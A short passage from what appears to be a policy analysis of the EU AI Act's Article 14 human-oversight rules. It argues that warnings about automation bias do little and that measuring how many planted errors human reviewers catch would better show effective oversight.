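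An agent that writes an activity-log function would normally fall outside these categories. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require reviewers to form a judgment before reading a rationale, or require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. A provider could try to meet the duty on automation bias with a warning or a training course, but a warning may do little. A general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes didn't change how medical students used its advice. A catch rate from planted errors would be much better evidence that people can oversee a system effectively.
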